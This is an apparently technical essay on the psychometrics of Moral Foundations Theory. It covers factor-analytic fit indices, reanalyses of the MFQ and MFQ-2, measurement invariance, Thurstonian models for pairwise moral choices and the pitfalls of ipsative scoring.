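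In an exploratory analysis, every item can load on every factor. Many sets of loadings then fit equally well, so the software "rotates" the solution towards one in which each item loads mainly on one factor. Some rotations, such as varimax, keep the factors uncorrelated, while others, such as oblimin, let them correlate.

Researchers still have to choose the number of factors. A common method, parallel analysis, uses eigenvalues, which measure how much variance each dimension captures, in units of one variable's variance. The two largest eigenvalues of the Norwegian matrix are about 2.7 and 1.3, and the other three are below 0.5. In random data from the same number of people, all five would be close to 1. Parallel analysis keeps a dimension only if its eigenvalue is larger than nearly all those from simulated random data, so it would keep two here.

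### What CFI and RMSEA measure

Both common fit measures are calculated from $\chi^2$, which grows with the gap between the model's correlations and the observed ones and with the number of respondents. If the model were exactly true, $\chi^2$ would on average equal its degrees of freedom, $df$. For the standard MFQ model, $df$ is 435 correlations minus 40 parameters, or 395. The excess, $\chi^2 - df$, measures misfit.

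The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) spreads the excess over the degrees of freedom and the $N$ people in the sample. The comparative fit index (CFI) instead compares it with the excess of a null model in which no items correlate at all, marked here with a zero:

$$\text{RMSEA} = \sqrt{\frac{\chi^2 - df}{df\,(N-1)}} \qquad\qquad \text{CFI} = 1 - \frac{\chi^2 - df}{\chi^2_0 - df_0}$$

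CFI has the same form as completeness, with the null model as the naive guess. The usual cut-offs for good fit, a CFI of at least 0.95 and an RMSEA of at most 0.06, come from a 1999 simulation study by Hu and Bentler. Many researchers accept 0.90 and 0.08. Atari and colleagues point out that later work criticises applying Hu and Bentler's cut-offs as fixed rules.

In the MFQ literature, RMSEA and CFI often disagree. In *Remapping the foundations of morality*, Zakharin and Bates fitted the standard model to 2,039 people in the United Kingdom and got an RMSEA of 0.074, which is acceptable by the looser standard, and a CFI of 0.724, which is very poor. The model's chi-square exceeded its degrees of freedom by 4,357. That is 27.6 percent of the null model's excess, so the null model's excess was about 15,800 and its RMSEA was 0.133.

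That last number explains the disagreement. MFQ items correlate weakly, so even the null model, which assumes no correlations, isn't very far off and is hard to improve on by much. In these data, a model with an RMSEA of 0.06 would have a CFI of only about 0.82, and a CFI of 0.95 would require an RMSEA of about 0.03. Some methodologists therefore disregard CFI when the null model's RMSEA is below 0.158, as it is here.

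They have a point, but it doesn't support the five-foundation model. Weak correlations also make RMSEA lenient, because a wrong model's errors in reproducing them are smaller. When Zakharin and Bates replaced the five foundations with two broad factors, one for care and fairness and one for everything else, RMSEA rose only from 0.074 to 0.076 and CFI fell only from 0.724 to 0.699. By either measure, loyalty, authority and sanctity added little as separate factors in this sample. They added more in a web sample of 7,130 people, where CFI was 0.750 for two factors and 0.813 for five.

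### The case for five factors

The first large test was *Mapping the Moral Domain* (2011), in which Jesse Graham, Jonathan Haidt and colleagues compared models with different numbers of factors in an international web sample of 34,476 people. The model with five correlated factors fitted best. *Confirmatory Factor Analysis of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire* (2014) repeated the comparison with 3,994 people from a national probability sample in New Zealand, called the five-factor fit "reasonable", and concluded that the model holds there. Tests on the 15 relevance items alone showed a better fit. *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable* (2019) used data from 30 societies and also favoured five factors.

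| Sample | Items | People | CFI | RMSEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International web sample | 30 | 34,476 | 0.824 | 0.046 |
| New Zealand | 30 | 3,994 | 0.829 | 0.063 |
| United Kingdom | 30 | 2,039 | 0.724 | 0.074 |
| Western countries | 15, relevance only | 4,971 | 0.94 | 0.05 |
| Non-Western countries | 15, relevance only | 1,997 | 0.94 | 0.06 |

Zakharin and Bates collected 19 published results for the best-fitting model in each sample, which usually had five factors. CFI ranged from 0.66 to 0.94, always below the 0.95 cut-off, while RMSEA met the 0.06 cut-off in eight of the 19. Five-factor models seem to usually fit better than the alternatives researchers tried but still leave a lot unexplained.

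### When foundations merge

Other researchers looked for factors without assuming there were five. In *Reanalysing the factor structure of the moral foundations questionnaire*, Harper and Rhodes (2021) gave 428 British people the MFQ plus nine items on liberty. Parallel analysis suggested five factors, but they kept only three (traditionalism, compassion and liberty), saying they wanted a simple and coherent measure.

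One of the two factors they dropped looks a lot like the loyalty foundation, since its strongest loadings were for showing a lack of loyalty (0.65) and betraying one's group (0.63). The other drew on statements about compassion, killing and fair laws, whereas all five compassion items in their final questionnaire are relevance ratings. Care and fairness may therefore have split according to how the questions were asked.

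In a second sample of 322 people, the three-factor model had a CFI of only 0.77. This rose to 0.87 after Harper and Rhodes removed five items, compared with 0.73 for the original five-factor model. The 0.87 and 0.73 aren't directly comparable, because the three-factor model was fitted to 18 selected items and the five-factor model to all 30.

The Norwegian data support merging in another way. The scores contain noise, which lowers the correlations between them. Cronbach's alpha, a rough estimate of the share of a score's variance that isn't noise, was 0.71 for loyalty and 0.68 for authority. Dividing their correlation of 0.67 by $\sqrt{0.71 \times 0.68}$ gives an estimated correlation of 0.96 between the underlying traits. For care and fairness the same correction gives 0.97. On these figures, it is hard to find a Norwegian who cares about loyalty but not authority. (The correction may overshoot,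 because shared question formats also push the scores together.)

If two foundations merge into one factor, the taxonomy separates concerns that vary together across people, but the distinction may still matter for predicting choices. Everyone who puts more weight on loyalty might also put more on authority, yet people could still find the average betrayal much worse than the average act of disobedience. A model that treated the two as one would then mispredict many choices.

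Failure to find five factors can also be due to the questionnaire used. De Buck and Pauwels (2023), in *Moral Foundations Questionnaire and Moral Foundations Sacredness Scale*, gave a Dutch translation of the 20-item short form to 1,496 students. The answers didn't support the five-factor model, and they discourage further use of the short form. The model did fit the same students' answers to another moral foundations questionnaire well, though the five scores were highly correlated.

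### When answers follow the question format

Akhtar, Francis and colleagues (2023), in *Testing the Moral Foundations Questionnaire within a Muslim society*, did not recover the five foundations when they surveyed 370 people aged 18 to 26 in Punjab, Pakistan. After they dropped three items, the answers formed two factors, one made up of relevance ratings and the other of agreement statements, and each mixed all five foundations. Scales made from the 12 best items of each type were internally consistent (alpha 0.89 and 0.88) but correlated at only 0.29. Religious people scored higher on the agreement scale (a correlation of 0.23) but not on the relevance scale (0.03).

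This reflects the questionnaire more than Pakistani morality. Some people call almost everything "extremely relevant", and others agree with almost any statement, so items in the same format correlate even when they measure different foundations. If every MFQ item loaded 0.4 on its foundation and 0.5 on its format, with all these factors uncorrelated, two care items in the same format would correlate at $0.4^2 + 0.5^2 = 0.41$. A care item and a loyalty item in the same format would correlate at 0.25, and two care items in different formats at 0.16. The two largest eigenvalues would be 5.3 and 4.3, and the next four about 1.6 each. An analyst who kept only two factors would recover the formats but not the foundations, even though every item measures its foundation.

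Akhtar and colleagues call some of their analyses confirmatory, but they rotated principal components, which is an exploratory method. They never tested a model with both foundations and formats, which is usually done by letting each item load on its foundation and on a factor for its format. Wormley, Scott and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Morality*, tested such a model in five samples totaling 464,229 people and found that including both kinds of factor greatly improved the fit. Doing so also changed how strongly the foundations correlated with people's attitudes and moral decisions, so ignoring format can distort findings about morality. Wormley, Scott and colleagues leave open whether the format factors mean anything beyond the way people use the two scales.

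In the British sample, adding format factors cut the excess misfit by 42 percent, with 30 more parameters. Going from two broad factors to five foundations had cut it by only 8 percent, with nine more parameters. The format factors therefore improved fit more even per parameter.

Using the same format for every item doesn't remove the problem, because people's habits in using the scale then affect every answer. The model can account for this with higher correlations between foundations, which may be part of why the relevance items alone reach a CFI of 0.94.

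### Repairs that add factors

Zakharin and Bates built a model that meets the usual cut-offs for fit. They developed it on half of the British sample, checked it on the other half, and tested it on four other datasets. The five studies included 11,496 people in total. These are the steps as they appear in the web sample of 7,130 people.

| Model | Parameters | CFI | RMSEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five foundations | 100 | 0.813 | 0.069 |
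| Adding two format factors | 130 | 0.877 | 0.058 |
| Adding two broad moral factors | 161 | 0.913 | 0.051 |
| Adding two more foundations | 172 | 0.931 | 0.046 |
| Adding a left-right factor | 202 | 0.955 | 0.039 |
| Adding a general factor | 232 | 0.971 | 0.033 |

(The parameter counts include 30 for the items' averages and 30 for their leftover variances, which the earlier count of 40 left out.)

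The two extra foundations come from splitting loyalty and sanctity. Loyalty divides into loyalty to country and loyalty to "clan", meaning family and community. The old sanctity foundation divides into purity, which covers disgusting or unnatural acts, and a narrower sanctity, which covers God and chastity. Authority loses two items. The one about obeying a commanding officer moves to loyalty to country, and the one about men's and women's roles moves to sanctity. Care and fairness keep all their items.

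A split suggests that the original category was too coarse, because it averages two concerns that vary separately. But items can also correlate because they share subject matter, even if they don't measure a distinct moral concern. This may be true of the country factor, whose three items are about love of country, pride in its history, and a soldier's duty to obey. New items that address the same concern through different subject matter would help distinguish these explanations.

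The left-right factor is a bigger problem for MFT than it looks. Fairness items, such as one on inherited wealth, load positively on it, while items on authority and national pride load negatively. Zakharin and Bates think it may reflect the political differences that the theory describes, though they allow that it could reflect social dominance or a wish to look good. But if politics affected answers only through the foundations, the correlations between foundations would already capture its effect. A separate factor improves the fit because some items are more political than others in the same foundation.

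The final model fits well but differs substantially from the original taxonomy. It has 13 factors, and each item loads on five of them: a foundation, a format, a broad moral factor, the left-right factor and the general factor. The two new foundations contributed 0.018 of the 0.158 gain in CFI, though they added only 11 parameters and their share might change if they were added earlier. Adding free loadings can never make $\chi^2$ worse, and very flexible factor models can fit even meaningless data well.

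A good overall fit also doesn't show how much of the variance the foundations explain. If an item has loadings of 0.3 on its foundation, 0.5 on the general factor and 0.4 on its format, squaring them shows that the foundation explains 9 percent of the item's variance, the general factor 25 percent and the format 16 percent. If most items were like this, the model could pass every cut-off even though the taxonomy explained very little. A direct check is to remove only the foundation factors and see how much the fit drops.

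The replications provide some evidence against overfitting. CFI was 0.963 in the half of the British sample used to build the model and 0.956 in the hold-out half. But Zakharin and Bates re-estimated the loadings on the new data, so they tested only whether the same arrangement of factors fits. A stricter test would keep the old loadings and measure how well they predict the new correlations, as a reward model has to predict choices outside its training data.

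### The revised questionnaire

The second version of the questionnaire, MFQ-2, replaces the two formats with a single one, in which people rate how well each of 36 statements describes them. There are six statements each for care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and sanctity. These six factors came partly from the data and partly from the researchers' design. Atari and colleagues began with 116 items written to cover six foundations. After a first round of tests, they gave 90 items to people in the United States, India and Iran and cut the list to 73. Parallel analyses of those items suggested between five and seven factors, depending on the settings, and the researchers specified six.

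The distinction between loyalty and authority was weak from the start. Among the 73 items, those about loyalty to country formed a clear factor, but those about loyalty to family loaded more on the authority factor. A later network analysis put loyalty and authority into a single cluster. In the main study, which used data from 19 countries, Atari and colleagues discarded 14 of 50 items because they loaded on more than one factor, which left the final 36.

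Dropping such items makes a questionnaire easier to score but weaker as evidence for the taxonomy. If a concern belongs equally to loyalty and authority, its items are removed, and the remaining items make moral concerns look more separate than they are. But selection alone can't easily produce six factors, and equality and proportionality had already formed separate factors among the 73 items, before this last cut.

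*Inspecting the factors of individualizing and binding moral value orientation* (Wild, Fobi and Möhring, 2025) quotes a CFI of 0.979 for the six-factor model from the paper by Atari and colleagues that introduced the MFQ-2. The fit was much lower within individual countries. CFI averaged 0.86, ranging from 0.79 in Argentina to 0.91 in the United Arab Emirates, and RMSEA was about 0.06 or 0.07 in every country. Atari and colleagues raised the average CFI to 0.89 by allowing correlated residuals for 21 pairs of items, each pair within one foundation. Nine of the 21 pairs were loyalty items, which is another sign that loyalty isn't a single factor.

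Recent tests in single countries have had mixed results. Cantarero, Wnęk and colleagues (2026), in *Proportionality as a predictor of utilitarian sacrifices*, report acceptable fit for six factors in three Polish studies with 765 people. Wild and colleagues tested 1,049 trainee teachers in Ghana and found a high CFI of 0.980 for six factors, but a single factor also reached 0.956. When they grouped the six foundations under two broader factors, the two factors correlated at 0.97.

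The Ghanaian figures also show how much CFI depends on the fit of the null model. The one-factor model in Ghana had an RMSEA of 0.062, only a little better than the British five-factor model's 0.074, but its CFI was 0.956, compared with 0.724 for the British model. The CFIs differ so much because the null model fit far worse in Ghana, where its RMSEA works out at about 0.29, more than double the British value. Wild and colleagues used an estimator designed for ordered answer categories, which tends to produce stronger correlations between items and therefore makes the null model fit worse. Six factors fit clearly better than one in Ghana, but a CFI above 0.95 can't be the evidence for them, because the one-factor model, which doesn't separate moral categories, also exceeds 0.95.

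### Measurement invariance

A taxonomy that claims to be universal should describe different groups in the same way. Measurement invariance is the statistical version of this requirement. For a person in group $g$, write the answer to item $j$ as

$$x_j = \tau_{jg} + \lambda_{jg} f + e_j$$

where the intercept $\tau_{jg}$ is the typical answer of someone at zero on the foundation. Researchers test a series of increasingly strict requirements. Configural invariance means that the same items belong to the same factors in every group. Metric or "weak" invariance adds equal loadings, scalar invariance adds equal intercepts, and strict invariance adds equal leftover variances. At each step, many researchers accept the stricter model if CFI falls by no more than 0.010.

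Scalar invariance matters when people compare averages. For example, people in two countries may be equally loyal but learn national history very differently at school. If this makes the average answer to "I am proud of my country's history" 0.6 points lower in one country, its average score on a six-item loyalty scale will be 0.1 points lower, and a researcher may mistake the effect of history lessons for a moral difference. Wild and colleagues describe a dispute between methodologists who consider scalar invariance essential for comparing averages and others who think weaker forms are enough for many psychological questions.

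The results don't support treating MFQ scores as interchangeable across groups. *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable* found five factors in both Western and non-Western samples from the 30 societies, but the loadings differed. This is better evidence that the groups share the five factors than that the questionnaire measures them in the same way. The Dutch short form failed even weak invariance between men and women.

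For the MFQ-2, Atari and colleagues compared 1,803 Christians, 909 Muslims and 815 people with no religion. Requiring equal loadings lowered CFI from 0.904 to 0.898, which passes, but requiring equal intercepts lowered it to 0.880, which doesn't. They advise caution in interpreting religious differences. Their comparison of women and men had the same outcome, with drops of 0.007 and 0.015. But CFI was only 0.744 to begin with, so passing the equal-loadings test shows only that the model fits women and men about equally badly.

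In Ghana, the MFQ-2 passed even strict invariance between women and men. An Italian study found no scalar invariance by gender, according to *Validation of the moral foundations questionnaire-2 (MFQ-2) in Germany* (Musa, Müller and Hopp, 2026), a plan for a study of about 1,200 Germans published before data collection. Musa and colleagues will explore the factor structure in one half of the sample and test it in the other. They will compare a six-factor model with a seven-factor version that splits loyalty into group and country, and will allow at most three correlated residuals, compared with 21 in the original study. They have also committed to report the full 36-item model regardless of how well it fits.

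## Factor analysis of pairwise judgments

Questionnaire ratings reflect both people's morals and their habits in using the rating scale. Asking people to choose the worse of two acts avoids many of these habits, since they can't pick both. But a researcher can't simply run an ordinary factor analysis on the choices, because it would produce factors even among unrelated acts.

### Why choices need their own model

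A choice depends only on the difference in severity between two acts, so choices that share an act are correlated even when people's views of the acts are unrelated. In the earlier example, suppose the severities of kicking a dog, mocking a stammer and a captain cheering for the rival side are uncorrelated, each with a variance of 1. The difference in severity between kicking the dog and mocking the stammer has a correlation of 0.5 with the difference between kicking the dog and the captain's cheering, because both include the severity of kicking the dog.

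The six pairwise differences among four unrelated acts have three eigenvalues of 2 and three of zero, before any random error. Parallel analysis would keep three factors, although the acts share none. The problem grows with the number of acts. Twenty unrelated acts make 190 pairs, whose differences have 19 eigenvalues of 10.

Pairwise choices also don't reveal any preference that applies equally to all the acts. Someone who finds every act one point more severe than a neighbour does will make the same choices. The data are therefore unaffected by a habit of calling everything "extremely relevant", but they also omit real differences in how strict people are.

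As a result, choices don't determine the correlations between people's views of different acts. Maydeu-Olivares and Hernández (2007), in *Identification and Small Sample Estimation of Thurstone's Unrestricted Model for Paired Comparisons*, show that one can replace every correlation $\rho$ with

$$\tilde\rho = c\rho + (1 - c)$$

and predict exactly the same choices, after rescaling the average severities and the random error. The constant $c$ can be any positive number that leaves a valid set of correlations. Suppose acts in the same category correlate at 0.4 and acts in different categories at 0. With $c = 0.5$, these become 0.7 and 0.5. Choices can therefore show that two care acts go together more closely than a care act and a loyalty act, but not whether people who care more about cruelty also care more about betrayal.

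### The Thurstonian factor model

The standard solution builds on a model of comparison that the psychologist Louis Thurstone published in 1927. Maydeu-Olivares and Böckenholt (2005), in *Structural Equation Modeling of Paired-Comparison and Ranking Data*, combine it with factor analysis. Person $p$ has a hidden severity for each act $i$,

$$t_{pi} = \mu_i + \sum_k \lambda_{ik}\,\eta_{pk} + \varepsilon_{pi}$$

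and picks $i$ over $j$ as the worse act if $t_{pi} - t_{pj} + e_{pij}$ is above zero. Here $\mu_i$ is the act's average severity, $\eta_{pk}$ is the person's position on factor $k$, and the loading $\lambda_{ik}$ is how strongly the act reflects that factor. If factor $k$ is care, $\eta_{pk}$ is how much more or less weight than average the person puts on care.

The model has two kinds of noise. The term $\varepsilon_{pi}$ represents a person's own view of one act, such as a dog owner's special horror at the dog-kicking, and affects every comparison that includes the act. The term $e_{pij}$ represents a slip or a passing mood that affects only one comparison, so it allows for inconsistent answers. Four acts make six pairs and 64 possible sets of answers, of which 24 correspond to a ranking and the other 40 are inconsistent.

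Thurstone assumed normally distributed noise, whereas the Bradley-Terry model assumes logistic noise, but this makes little practical difference. To fit the factor model, Maydeu-Olivares and Böckenholt first estimate the correlations between the hidden differences behind the yes-or-no choices. They then look for the averages, loadings and noise variances that best reproduce those correlations and the share of people choosing each option. Because the model specifies which acts are in which pairs, it accounts for the correlations that arise when pairs share an act and doesn't attribute them to factors.

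In their worked example, Maydeu-Olivares and Böckenholt asked 294 Spanish students to choose one car from each of the 21 possible pairs of seven compact cars. A model with unrelated preferences fitted badly, as did a model with one factor ($p = 0.01$). Two factors fitted well ($p = 0.50$), and a third didn't significantly improve the fit. After plotting the loadings, they interpreted the two factors as size and sturdiness.

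Loadings on the factors behind the students' disagreements accounted for only 52 percent of the variance in the cars' average popularity.

### Four acts and two factors

This model represents a taxonomy by fixing some loadings at zero, so care acts can load only on the care factor and loyalty acts only on the loyalty factor. The left half of this table shows made-up loadings that follow this rule.

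| Act | Care | Loyalty | Care, shifted | Loyalty, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kicks dog | 1.2 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Mocks stammer | 0.6 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Captain cheers rival | 0 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| Employee praises competitor | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

The right half adds 0.3 to every loading. Only differences between loadings affect choices, so the two halves predict the same choices even though the right half has no zeros. The taxonomy therefore requires all acts outside a category to have the same loading on its factor, but that loading need not be zero.

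Each act can be plotted as a point, with its care loading on the horizontal axis and its loyalty loading on the vertical axis. Under the taxonomy, the care acts lie on a horizontal line and the loyalty acts on a vertical one, while a free two-factor model allows the points to lie anywhere. If the two factors may correlate, the axes can tilt, and any two nonparallel lines can serve as the care and loyalty lines. Two points always lie on a line, so with two acts per category the taxonomy can hardly fail to fit.

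The taxonomy can be tested only once each category has a third act. Suppose the third act that the researcher labels a care violation is a man's refusal to visit his dying brother. If people who value loyalty condemn it especially strongly, its point will lie off the line through the dog-kicker and the mocker, and the taxonomy will fit worse than the free model. According to Maydeu-Olivares and Böckenholt, six acts are also the minimum for fitting two free factors, unless one assumes that the personal noise $\varepsilon$ has the same variance for every act.

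With $n$ acts in two categories, the taxonomy has $n$ loadings and one factor correlation, or $n + 1$ parameters. The free model has $2n - 3$ parameters, after subtracting those for shifts and rotations that don't affect its predictions. The difference in $\chi^2$ between the models therefore tests $n - 4$ restrictions, which is two for six acts. With 30 vignettes in five foundations, the taxonomy has 40 parameters and the free model has 135, which gives 95 restrictions. Held-out choices can again show how much a rejection matters.

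If all acts in a category have equal loadings, they share one point in the factor space, and choices reveal only how much a person cares about one category relative to another. Five such categories produce four dimensions in choice data, so finding four dimensions is not evidence that one of the five foundations is missing.

### What the data must contain

The model needs several judgments from each person, since a single choice can't show how that person's choices are related. Maydeu-Olivares and Brown show in *Item response modeling of paired comparison and ranking data* that how much a choice reveals about a person's position on a factor depends on the difference between the two acts' loadings on that factor. If the loadings are equal, the choice reveals nothing about the person's position.

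Suppose that care and loyalty weights are uncorrelated, each with a variance of 1, and that each act loads 0.5 on its own factor. Each act's personal noise has a variance of 1 and the slips have a variance of 0.3, as in some of Maydeu-Olivares and Brown's simulations. If a person judges six evenly matched pairs of a care act and a loyalty act, with no act repeated, the estimate of that person's relative weight has a reliability of about 0.43, meaning that less than half of the variation in the estimates reflects real differences between people. With thirty pairs, the reliability is about 0.79. A choice between two care acts with loadings of 0.6 and 0.4 provides about a twelfth as much information as a choice between a care act and a loyalty act.

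Factor analysis of pairwise judgments also requires many people. In simulations with one factor and 12 items, 200 people were enough to estimate loadings accurately if every pair had the same error variance, but each simulated person judged all 66 pairs. With only six items, accurate estimates required 1,000 people.

The comparisons must also connect every act to every other, directly or through a chain of comparisons. If care acts were compared only with loyalty acts, and fairness acts only with sanctity acts, no chain would connect a care act to a fairness act, and the model couldn't place all four categories in one space. Some pairs can be left out, as long as these chains exist and the same people judge different parts of them.

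Finally, factor analysis requires people to disagree about the pairs. If 98 percent of 300 people pick the same act in a pair, only six dissent. For two such pairs, the expected number of people who dissent on both is 0.12 if the choices are unrelated, so the data contain almost no information about whether the same people tend to dissent. The left and right rank the American vignettes similarly (a correlation of 0.91), so many random pairs of vignettes would suit factor analysis poorly. Pairs with similar average severity are better because opinion on them is more evenly divided.

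### Choosing the number of factors when judgments are few

Most preference datasets fall far short of these requirements. In the American vignette experiment, each person judged six pairs. That gives about 35,000 cases of one person judging two different pairs, but there are more than two million possible combinations of two pairs. Most of the correlations that the standard method starts from therefore can't be estimated.

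A low-rank model avoids this problem by describing each person with a few numbers and using the same loadings for everyone. Reward factorization, mentioned earlier as a way to personalise a reward model, is one version. To choose the number of factors, or rank, the researcher can hide some of each person's choices, estimate that person's position from the rest, and compare how well each rank predicts the hidden choices. The result might look like this.

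| Model | Held-out log loss |
|---|---|
| No differences between people | 0.640 |
| One free factor | 0.624 |
| Two free factors | 0.620 |
| Three free factors | 0.622 |
| Personal weights on the taxonomy's categories | 0.632 |

Here the data support two factors, since a third makes predictions slightly worse. That doesn't mean people differ in only two ways, as more judgments per person might support a third. The taxonomy's personal weights improve the loss by 0.008, compared with 0.020 for the two free factors, so they capture 40 percent of the disagreement that the best free model can predict. This number tests the individual-differences claim directly. (To predict choices about new acts, the free model would have to compute its loadings from the acts' text.)

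The other option is to analyse groups instead of individuals. Thousands of judgments from one country can give accurate severity estimates for that country, and a researcher could then factor the differences between countries. However, this can yield at most one fewer factor than there are groups, so two countries can differ along only one dimension. Averaging also removes disagreement within each group, which may fall along different dimensions from the differences between groups.

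### Three decompositions that are easy to confuse

Several methods extract "dimensions of preference" from choices, but they don't all measure how people differ.

| Method | What varies | What a result matching the taxonomy would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Factors of people | Judgments of the same acts by different people | People disagree along the taxonomy's lines |
| Principal components of answers | Features of the two options | The options differ along the taxonomy's lines |
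| Clusters of items | Acts, by their severity or meaning | Acts in a category resemble each other |

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) use principal component analysis to build Decomposed Reward Models in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*. For each of 550,000 comparisons, they subtract the rejected answer's embedding from the chosen answer's. They find the directions in which the resulting vectors vary most and treat each direction as a separate reward model. An embedding with 2,048 numbers gives 2,048 directions. To adapt to a new user, they weight the directions by how well each predicts a few of that user's choices.

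The method doesn't use annotators' identities, so the same comparisons and choices would give the same directions whether they came from one person with many concerns, many people with identical preferences, or many people with one concern each. The directions also depend little on what people chose. The calculation uses the average of $zz^\top$, and swapping the chosen and rejected answers changes $z$ to $-z$, which leaves $zz^\top$ the same. Choices enter directly only through the average of $z$, which Luo and colleagues subtract first, and reversing every choice would leave the directions unchanged. Preferences also enter indirectly, because most of the embeddings came from reward models already trained on preferences.

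The method can still help with prediction. On a benchmark with criteria such as humor and scientific rigor, adapting to five examples per criterion gave an average accuracy of 0.900, compared with 0.714 for an ordinary reward model with the same embeddings. Random directions with the same adaptation reached 0.848, so most of the improvement didn't require the principal components. The "users" in this test were criteria, not people with stable moral differences. If a component separated harmful answers from harmless ones, that would show that the dataset contains such pairs, but not that annotators disagree about harm.

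Clusters of items can mislead in a similar way. In the earlier example with shared weights, the acts form two perfect clusters even though nobody disagrees about them.

### The moral foundations conflict task

The largest body of forced-choice evidence on MFT comes from Ahluwalia-McMeddes, Moore and colleagues, in *Moral trade-offs reveal foundational representations that predict unique variance in political attitudes* (*British Journal of Social Psychology*, 2024). To capture people's intuitions with less influence from their political self-image, they used a moral foundations conflict task, in which people quickly choose between two short phrases from different foundations. For example, people decide whether it is worse to be cruel (care) or promiscuous (purity), or whether it is better to be respectful (authority) or compassionate (care).

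Each person made 160 choices, 16 for each pair of foundations. A foundation's score is the share of its appearances in which the person chose it. The final samples had 75, 99, 89 and 700 people. On average, a person's ranking of the foundations by these scores agreed moderately with their ranking from the MFQ. The average Kendall correlation ranged from 0.47 to 0.61, so roughly three out of four pairs of foundations were in the same order. Counting tones or drinking a small dose of alcohol during the experiment didn't noticeably change this agreement, which fits the idea that the choices are intuitive.

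Ahluwalia-McMeddes and colleagues also modelled response times in the first study. Their model assumes that a person decides once the evidence reaches a threshold, and the drift rate is how fast that evidence builds up. They ranked each person's foundations by MFQ score and estimated a drift rate for each pair of ranks. Drift rates were higher when the ranks were further apart, and generally also when both foundations ranked higher. The researchers consider this consistent with MFT's claim that there are distinct foundations.

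The pattern is consistent with the theory, but it is weak evidence for these five categories. People who ranked five kinds of fruit and then chose between them would probably also decide faster between their first and fifth than between their first and second. Because the ranks differ from person to person, the analysis also can't show whether, for example, loyalty and authority are one concern. Ahluwalia-McMeddes and colleagues assigned the phrases to foundations beforehand and didn't fit a factor model to the choices, so they didn't test whether the phrases within a foundation belong together.

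They also conclude that the task outperforms the MFQ, partly because a model relating task scores to political attitudes had a much lower AIC. But AIC can't be used to compare models of different outcomes, since it depends on the outcomes' units. The same models explained more of the variance in MFQ scores than in task scores for four of the five foundations, including authority (48 versus 31 percent).

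### Scores that must sum to a constant

The conflict task's five scores depend on one another because each choice gives a point to one foundation instead of another. Apart from the effect of a few excluded trials, the scores sum to 2.5, so a person can't score high on all five. Psychologists call such scores ipsative.

If $k$ scores sum to a constant, the variance of their sum is zero. With equal variances $\sigma^2$ and an average correlation of $\bar\rho$, this means that

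$$k\sigma^2 + k(k-1)\bar\rho\,\sigma^2 = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \bar\rho = -\frac{1}{k-1}$$

With five foundations, the average correlation between the task's foundation scores has to be $-0.25$, whatever people's moral views are. In the sample of 700, the ten correlations average $-0.245$. The same people's scores on the Moral Foundations Questionnaire have an average correlation of 0.29.

Individual correlations can change even more. Care and authority correlate at 0.02 in the MFQ and at $-0.57$ in the task. Relative scoring alone can produce a negative correlation of this size, since subtracting each person's average MFQ score from their five MFQ scores would change 0.02 to about $-0.68$. The task result therefore isn't enough by itself to show a moral conflict that the questionnaire missed.

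Brown and Maydeu-Olivares (2012), in *How IRT Can Solve Problems of Ipsative Data in Forced-Choice Questionnaires*, explain that maximum likelihood factor analysis is impossible with ipsative scores because any score can be calculated exactly from the others. Principal components analysis is still possible, but it tends to produce artificial components that set some traits against others. A researcher could easily mistake one of these for a moral divide between care and fairness on one side and loyalty, authority and sanctity on the other.

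Correlations with outside measures are also distorted, because the covariances of the scores with any other variable must sum to zero. If authoritarian attitudes go with higher scores on some foundations, they must go with lower scores on others. In the sample of 700, authoritarianism correlated with care at $-0.11$ in the MFQ and $-0.37$ in the task. Ahluwalia-McMeddes and colleagues consider the task's results more compatible with theory, but subtracting each person's average from their MFQ scores would move the MFQ correlation to about $-0.6$.

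The same caution applies to relative scores calculated from ratings, which Jonason (2023) proposes as a supplement to ordinary scores in *How do the moral foundations attract the needle of a moral compass?* In a study of 1,283 people, women scored higher than men on absolute care, fairness and purity, while men scored higher on *relative* loyalty and authority. The relative difference can arise even if men and women rate loyalty and authority the same, because women's higher ratings on the other three foundations lower their relative scores on these two. Jonason favors relative scores because everyday decisions often force people to choose between foundations, and relative weights are indeed what matters for predicting such choices. But relative scores can't show how many separate foundations there are, or which ones truly oppose each other.

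A Thurstonian model avoids much of the artefact because it models each choice as a comparison instead of adding up points. *Development of a Forced-Choice Personality Inventory via Thurstonian Item Response Theory (TIRT)* used one to test a predefined taxonomy, the five standard personality traits. It applied the model to 25 blocks of three statements and found adequate support for the five traits, although some fit indices disagreed.

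But the model can't always recover absolute scores. Simulations in *Can High-Dimensional Questionnaires Resolve the Ipsativity Issue of Forced-Choice Response Formats?* (Schulte, Holling and Bürkner, 2020) found that the estimates stay partly ipsative when all items point in the same direction, even with 30 traits. Moral vignettes usually point in the same direction, since people who value loyalty more see every loyalty violation as worse. A researcher could add acts that loyal people find *less* wrong, such as lying to protect a friend, though these would also involve other foundations.

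No published study seems to have fitted a Thurstonian factor model to choices between moral foundations. The conflict task's public data would be a good place to start. The largest sample contains about 112,000 choices among 75 phrases. The task never pairs two phrases from the same foundation, but comparisons with phrases from other foundations link them indirectly. It also never pairs a virtue with a vice, so a researcher would have to analyse virtues and vices separately or assume that the same personal weights apply to both.

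## Random categories and flexible models as controls

A model that gives every vignette its own severity score can match any set of average severities exactly. Its perfect fit is not evidence about morality, because it would fit just as well if people thought queue-jumping was worse than murder. A moral taxonomy is much less flexible but still has some flexibility, so interpreting its fit requires knowing how well it would have fitted meaningless data.

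### Restrictiveness

Fudenberg, Gao and Liang, in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2026), answer this question by fitting a model to made-up data. They draw many data sets at random, find the version of the model that fits each one best, and compare its average error with that of a simple baseline:

$$\text{restrictiveness} = \frac{E[d(\text{model}, f)]}{E[d(\text{baseline}, f)]}$$

Here $f$ is a made-up data set and $d$ is the error in fitting it. A model with a restrictiveness of 0 can fit anything, while one with a restrictiveness of 1 fits made-up data no better than the baseline does.

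The restrictiveness measure depends on how close a model gets to the data, because counting exact matches can be misleading. In one example from the paper, a data set is two numbers between 0 and 1. One model allows every pair in which the second number is larger. Another divides the possible pairs into a grid and allows every other cell, like a checkerboard. Each model fits half of all data sets exactly. But every pair is in or close to an allowed cell of the checkerboard, so that model's restrictiveness is only about 0.02, compared with 0.30 for the first model.

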